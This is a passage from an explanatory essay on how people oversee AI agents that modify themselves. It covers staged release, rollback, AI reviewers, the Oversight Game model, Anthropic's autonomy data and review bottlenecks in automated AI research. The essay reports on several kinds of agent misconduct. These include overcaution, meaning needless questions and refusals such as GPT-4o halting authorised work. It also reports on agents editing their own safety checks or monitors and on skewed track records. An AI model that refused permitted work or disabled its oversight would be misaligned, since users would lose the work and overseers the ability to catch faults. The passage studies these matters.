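An agent limited to ten proposals a year has a reason to put many edits into each one, which makes each proposal harder to judge. It may be better to limit how many proposals can wait for review at once, so that the agent stops producing them when the manager falls behind. Urgent repairs would need a separate route.

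The size of a change is also a poor guide to its importance, especially for weights. GPT-6 Astra greatly improved a small model's maths by changing a tiny fraction of its weights, and someone could presumably remove a safety behaviour with an equally small edit. A limit on size therefore works better for code, where a reviewer can read every changed line, although a single line can still remove a check.

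### Staging the release and keeping a way back

A company can give a new version a small share of the work and expand its role if nothing goes wrong, instead of relying on one decision. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a robot system that adopts a new controller only after a trial period. On one physical task, the new version raised the success rate from 35% to 70% (from 7 to 14 successes in 20 tests). On another, the new version failed several trial attempts and the system restored the old one. Success stayed at 40%, so the rejected update did little harm.

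A trial, like a test before release, can miss rare faults. It can also miss harm that appears only after the trial ends or when many copies of the system run at once.

Staff need to be able to restore the old version if they find a fault, because mistaken approvals are much more tolerable when they can be reversed. With a 1% error rate, the manager would approve about five unsafe changes in 500. If staff find and reverse each one within a week, the agent runs with a fault for about five weeks in total instead of keeping all five permanently.

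Restoring an old version works only if that version still runs. Luo and colleagues point out that an old component may be incompatible with a newer model, memory format or control program, so staff should restore a set of versions that work together. For example, version 13 of the matching script might be unable to read notes that version 14 has saved in a new format. Staff should practise the restoration before they approve the change. Restoring software also can't repair a crushed object or recall an email, so being able to restore the old version is no reason to approve an irreversible action more readily.

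### Using AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read every line of every proposal and doesn't get tired. It may also notice faults in the tests. Wang found that when an agent declined to change one of a robot's skills and explained why, it was often pointing to a real bug in the testing system.

Repeated checks can make such a reviewer very reliable, at least in theory. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, shows that if each check is wrong at most a third of the time and the checks are independent, the majority verdict of N checks is wrong with probability at most

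e^(−N/18)

With 101 checks, that is under 0.4%. But Lu points out that correlated judgements from AI systems don't meet the independence condition, so asking one model 101 times may produce the same mistake each time.

Current AI judges also have trouble with some kinds of evidence. Luo and colleagues cite FailBench, which tested 13 models that judge from images whether a robot has succeeded. The best scored 0.77 for balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks with a lot of contact. Improving a judge can also be slow. For *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes programs to check agents' work, four of 32 rounds of attempted improvement led to an accepted change.

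AI reviewers are more promising for directing human attention than for replacing it. Luo and colleagues describe VeriFine, in which an agent revises a judge's criteria and asks human experts to settle disagreements. On questions about driving, this raised the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings from 0.55 to 0.85. The database company could similarly let AI reviewers reject faulty proposals and send the manager any they disagree on, along with every change that affects a check or a permission. She should also examine a random sample of the changes that all the reviewers accepted, because reviewers that miss the same fault will not disagree about it.

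## How much useful autonomy do these rules cost?

Whenever an agent asks a question or proposes a change to itself, somebody has to read it, and the work may have to wait. Suppose the database agent handles 400 requests a day and refers 40 of them to the manager. This creates five separate costs:

- Delay: if she takes 90 minutes on average to reply, those requests finish a total of 60 hours late. This matters little if the agent does other work in the meantime, but a lot if a customer is waiting on the phone.
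- Human labour: at three minutes each, the questions take two hours of her day.
- Tasks left undone: she may never answer some questions, and staff may stop giving the agent work that they expect it to send back.
- Harm from inaction: if a thief has taken over a customer's account and the agent must ask before locking it, the thief can keep placing orders.
- Slower improvement: a better matching script has to wait for approval, and so does a repair to a faulty safety check.

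A company can often reduce one drawback only by making another worse. Hiring a second manager would shorten the wait but add a salary. Dropping any question that nobody answers within an hour would save labour but leave more tasks undone. The drawbacks also affect different people, since the company pays for the manager's time but the customer bears much of the harm when a stolen account stays open.

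### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model how an agent and a person could learn when oversight is worthwhile. They leave a trained agent unchanged and add a layer that chooses at each step whether to "play", which means going ahead with the agent's proposed action, or "ask". At the same time, the person chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". If the layer asks and the person oversees, she can allow the action, replace it or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

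The person therefore can't stop an agent that chooses to play. Overman and Bayati designed the game this way to study what would make an agent ask voluntarily when forced intervention is impractical or impossible. Their model extends the off-switch game from one decision to many, and the agent learns from experience when to defer rather than deferring because it is unsure what the person wants.

In the main version of the game, both players receive the same reward at each step:

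−λ × (1 if the action is unsafe) − c₁ × (1 if the agent asks) − c₂ × (1 if the person oversees)

Here λ is the penalty for an unsafe action, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of asking and overseeing. One of their experiments used λ = 50 and c₁ = c₂ = 0.1. Suppose a proposed action has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and oversight always prevents the harm. The average rewards for that step are then:

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
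|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −5 | −5.1 |
| Agent asks | −5.1 | −0.2 |

Asking and overseeing together is by far the best combination, and with these values it is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 0.4%. But neither player can reach it alone. An agent that asks a person who always trusts loses 0.1 and gains nothing, and so does a person who oversees an agent that never asks. The agent could therefore keep playing and the person keep trusting, even though both would do better if they switched to asking and overseeing together.

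Overman and Bayati prove that if any pair of policies avoids every unsafe action, then there is a safe pair that uses the least oversight and that neither player can improve on alone while keeping the system safe. They also prove that their learning method tends to reach a stable pair, but this could be the bad one in the table. Whether the players find the good one depends on how much they explore during training.

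### When does more autonomy leave people no worse off?

The main theorem applies to potential games. In such a game, when one player changes policy, that player's total expected reward changes by exactly as much as a shared quantity Φ. The two totals can then be written as

agent's value = Φ + A

person's value = Φ + H

where A depends only on the person's policy and H only on the agent's. Suppose the agent stops asking in one situation and gains by it. The person's policy hasn't changed, so neither has A, and Φ must have risen by the amount the agent gained. The person's value changes by the same amount plus any change in H. She is therefore no worse off as long as H doesn't fall when the agent stops asking. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption, and it means that she gets no private benefit from the questions themselves.

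Suppose the database agent stops asking about routine merges, and Φ rises by 2 because this saves time. If the manager got nothing else from the questions, she gains at least 2 as well. But the questions may have kept her familiar with the agent's work. If that familiarity was worth 3 to her, losing it leaves her 1 worse off, although the agent gained.

When both players receive the same reward, the condition always holds, but the theorem adds little because anything that benefits the agent benefits the person by definition. The difficult part is getting an agent to have that reward. Overman and Bayati also describe a version in which the rewards differ and the person can intervene only by shutting the system down. This version requires every proposed action to be worth at least as much to the person as to the agent. It therefore doesn't cover many of the cases where people most need protection,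 such as an agent that values getting its user into a gym class and gives no weight to the stranger it removes.

A weaker guarantee applies when each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ at every step. If the agent gains by playing instead of asking, the person can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current step's. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, this limit is 40, almost as large as the penalty of 50 for an unsafe action. Over a long task, small differences between what the agent and the person want can therefore remove most of the protection.

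### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, a program learned to cross a 10-by-12 grid by an efficient route. Overman and Bayati then put lava, which the program had never learned to avoid, in three places on that route. The simulated overseer had no information about the way to the goal, and when it intervened, it chose at random among moves that avoided the lava. During training, the rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and the program still reached the goal. Both players began by intervening about half the time and ended at 28.2%.

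The second experiment used 144 scenarios based on ToolEmu, a collection of simulated tasks for agents that use software tools. In one scenario, the user wants to give guests access through a smart lock, but the agent has to work out which guests and for how long. Overman and Bayati trained two versions of a Qwen3 language model with 30.5 billion weights, one to act as the agent and the other as the human. They trained on 114 scenarios, tested on the other 30, and repeated the training ten times.

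On average, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and only 3.9% of safe ones. The simulated human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. The two models learned to coordinate without sending each other messages, so a system can in principle learn when to defer from rewards alone.

But no person took part. The simulated human never got tired, and whenever it oversaw a question, the system either continued safely or stopped. Safe and risky steps were also easier to tell apart than in ordinary work. Safe steps carried no risk, while going ahead with a risky step typically had a 70% to 95% chance of causing harm. A model that can tell these apart may still fail to notice a 2% chance of deleting the wrong archive.

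### How people and agents divide control in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data from real users. Much of it comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where a "turn" lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026 that figure had passed 45 minutes, and it later declined somewhat.

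The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed, and that people were giving models less autonomy than the models could handle. Its own staff's experience fits this view. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Anthropic sells the product, and it used Claude to judge which sessions had succeeded.

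Users supervised the agent differently as they gained experience.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action has automatic approval | About 20%, for users with under 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9% |

New users tend to approve each action before it happens, so they have less reason to interrupt. Experienced users more often let Claude work and step in when something needs correcting. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee Claude rather than a loss of oversight. That is plausible, but experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, and people who distrusted the agent may have given up before their 750th session. The figures also don't show how many harmful actions each group let through.

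Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of its stops, Claude offered the user a choice of approaches in 35%, tried to clarify a request in 13% and sought approval for an action in 11%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In these cases the person knew something the agent hadn't asked about, so an agent's own questions can't entirely replace supervision.

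Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. This suggests that a fallback rule for irreversible actions could reduce useful autonomy very little. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each approval takes a minute, a person would need almost 17 hours to approve everything, but only eight minutes to approve the eight actions that would be irreversible at that rate. The true share may be higher in some businesses, since nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, and Claude classified them without seeing how separate actions combined.

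Based on this evidence, Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, and to ask instead whether people can monitor an agent and intervene when necessary. This is good advice for most reversible work, but it is less suitable for an email to ten thousand customers, which nobody can stop once it is sent, or for an edit that disables the monitor.

### Needless questions

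Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may have asked unnecessary questions but doesn't count them. Even a low rate can add up when most steps are safe. Suppose 5 steps in 1,000 are risky and an agent asks at the average rates in Overman and Bayati's second experiment. It would ask at about 5 risky steps and 39 safe ones, so only about one question in nine would be useful. In one of their training runs, the agent asked at 19.3% of safe steps, which would mean 192 unnecessary questions per 1,000 steps.

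A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions estimated average use at 20 hours a week. If a user spent one minute in every ten answering a needless question, they would waste two of those hours. The user may also start approving requests without reading them, so asking too often can reduce the safety that asking was meant to provide.

A needless refusal is worse for the user than a needless question, because the user can answer a question but may have to do a refused task without help. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's tests, telling GPT-4o to pause when in doubt stopped nearly all its authorised work, while a separate program that checked for specific gaps let most of it continue. The difference suggests that badly designed triggers cause much of the lost autonomy, and that companies can avoid this loss without giving up fallbacks.

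### Will human gates become the bottleneck?

The authorisation rule may take away more useful autonomy as AI systems do more of the work of improving AI. Suppose one round of improvement takes nine days of research, followed by one day of human review. The table shows what happens if AI speeds up the research but not the review.

| Speed of research | Days per round with review | Days without review | How much faster the developer works by dropping review |
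|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 | 9 | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 1.09 | 0.09 | 12 times |

At first, a developer gains little by dropping the review. Once research is a hundred times faster, a company without review could complete twelve rounds for each one completed by a competitor that kept it. The competitor would then have a strong reason to drop its own review, even if everyone would prefer both companies to keep theirs.

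*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models AI development as a loop, agrees that human review can become a limit as the amount of research rises, but so can experimental capacity and secure execution. According to the paper, the loop can still be strong with many people in it if they evaluate and use the AI's contributions efficiently.

How much a gate slows progress also depends on the kind of change. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the training run for a leading model can take three months or more. A two-day review of the finished model would add about 2% to a 90-day run. The same review would account for nearly all the time needed for a scaffold edit that takes ten minutes to write and test. Developers can therefore accept careful approval of new models more easily than of small edits,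 and a mistake in a new model could also affect the most people.

This could change if developers find ways to improve models without long training runs. Chan and colleagues cite estimates, based on past progress, that the pace of AI research could rise tenfold in about a year and a half once AI systems did all of it. This assumes that returns to research stay as estimated and that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power, slows progress. A one-week review would then delay as much progress as a review of about ten weeks does today. But it would also cover ten times as much change, so there would be more reason to have it.

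Delay can also harm safety. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems might speed up safety research, and that cyber defences may be able to improve as fast as attacks. An approval requirement that delayed attackers' tools and defenders' repairs equally would not necessarily make anyone safer.

### Is shared improvement faster as well as safer?

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), from Meta's AI research group, argue that developers should build systems that are good at doing research with people, from choosing problems and designing experiments to analysing errors. They reject the assumption that removing people would speed up the research. They call their approach "co-improvement" because people's knowledge is supposed to grow along with the system's ability.

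Weston and Foerster argue that people and AI systems are currently good at different things. Past breakthroughs often combined a new method with new data, as when the AlexNet neural network learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Researchers tried many approaches that failed before they found these combinations. Weston and Foerster expect people and AI together to find the next ones sooner than an AI system that is not yet ready to do research alone.

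They argue that having people take part at every stage is safer because it gives people more chances to steer the work and notice a badly specified goal. They contrast this with proposals for AI to learn mainly from its own experience, quoting one that accepts that such learning "provides fewer opportunities for humans to intervene".

Weston and Foerster report no experiments, so their claim about speed is a forecast. It also depends on people continuing to contribute something that AI can't, yet Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic that AI systems completed 1% of the company's AI research with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. These figures suggest that the period in which collaboration is clearly faster could be short, though they don't show that the work went faster without people.

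The safety argument for keeping people involved doesn't depend on their being faster than AI systems. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems. A company that keeps its researchers involved may therefore progress more slowly but make better decisions about which changes to approve. However, a researcher could work alongside an AI system every day and still have no power to reject its changes.

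### What Chan and colleagues ask for

The authors of the September 2026 paper include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They don't ask for a person to approve every change. They want governments to get more information about automated AI research, develop ways to control its pace and prepare society for the effects. Their proposals for governments to consider include:

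- Requiring developers to report how much of their research AI systems do, how fast the systems are improving, how people oversee them and what incidents occur.
- Having independent evaluators test systems before developers use them internally, or placing auditors or supervisors inside the companies.
- Making further development or use conditional on adequate safety measures or wider consultation, or limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period.
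- Preparing ways to pause particular research work in data centres.
- Requiring some tests and uses to take place in isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection.

Limiting the pace of AI development would make it easier to keep requirements for human approval. If every company may take only one large step in capability each quarter, a company that saves a week by skipping review gains little. But each company has to trust that the others aren't cheating, so Chan and colleagues also ask for tools to verify compliance. They warn that governments could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one, and that delay would also hold back benefits such as medical cures.

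### Ways to lower the cost

Most of the savings in everyday work come from letting agents take more reversible actions without asking. If 32 of the manager's 40 daily questions concern actions that staff can easily undo, letting the agent proceed with those would cut the time she spends answering from two hours to 24 minutes. Staff still have to notice mistakes while they can be undone, so they should check a sample of the actions and limit the total number. This helps less with self-modification, because an edit that takes a second to undo may already have switched off the check that would have revealed it.

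A company can avoid more delay by approving a bounded class of changes to the agent in advance, as medical regulators already allow. One useful class is changes that only restrict the agent, such as giving up its permission to delete or switching off a faulty merging tool. The agent could make these changes at once and the manager could review them the next morning, which would speed up some safety repairs. The class would need to exclude restrictions on functions that other people depend on, such as switching off the tool that locks stolen accounts.

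A company can also extend autonomy as the agent builds a record. The manager checks every case of one kind at first, and stops when the record is good enough. If the agent makes no mistakes in n similar, independent cases, she can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Suppose, as in the threshold rule, that a right action gains 1 and asking loses 1. If a wrong action loses 99, the error rate must be below 2%, which takes about 150 cases without a mistake to establish. If it loses 999, the rate must be below 0.2%, which takes about 1,500. At eight cases a day, 150 cases would take about a month of working days, and 1,500 would take most of a year.

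### A good record on easy tasks

This calculation works only if future cases resemble past ones. Suppose the agent gets 99.9% of easy merges right but only 80% of difficult ones. If 990 of its first 1,000 merges were easy, it would make about three mistakes, for a success rate of 99.7%. The manager might then let it combine the records of two companies after a takeover. If nearly all of those merges were difficult, about one in five would be wrong.

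The manager may have caused the problem by keeping the difficult merges for herself. The agent can also cause it by asking whenever it is unsure, because its record of acting alone will contain only the cases it found easy. The record then partly reflects the manager's judgement and is weak evidence of what the agent would do if she told it to stop asking.

People may also check agents' work less on difficult tasks. In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Software is unusually easy to test, so a coding agent's record may be more accurate than an agent's record in law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

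Staff can guard against these errors by keeping separate records for easy and difficult cases, and by testing the agent on difficult cases with known answers before giving it more freedom. They should continue random checks afterwards and restore full checking after a serious mistake. An agent that changes its matching script would have to qualify again to merge accounts without full checking, but it could keep its freedom to send invoices if invoicing doesn't use the script.
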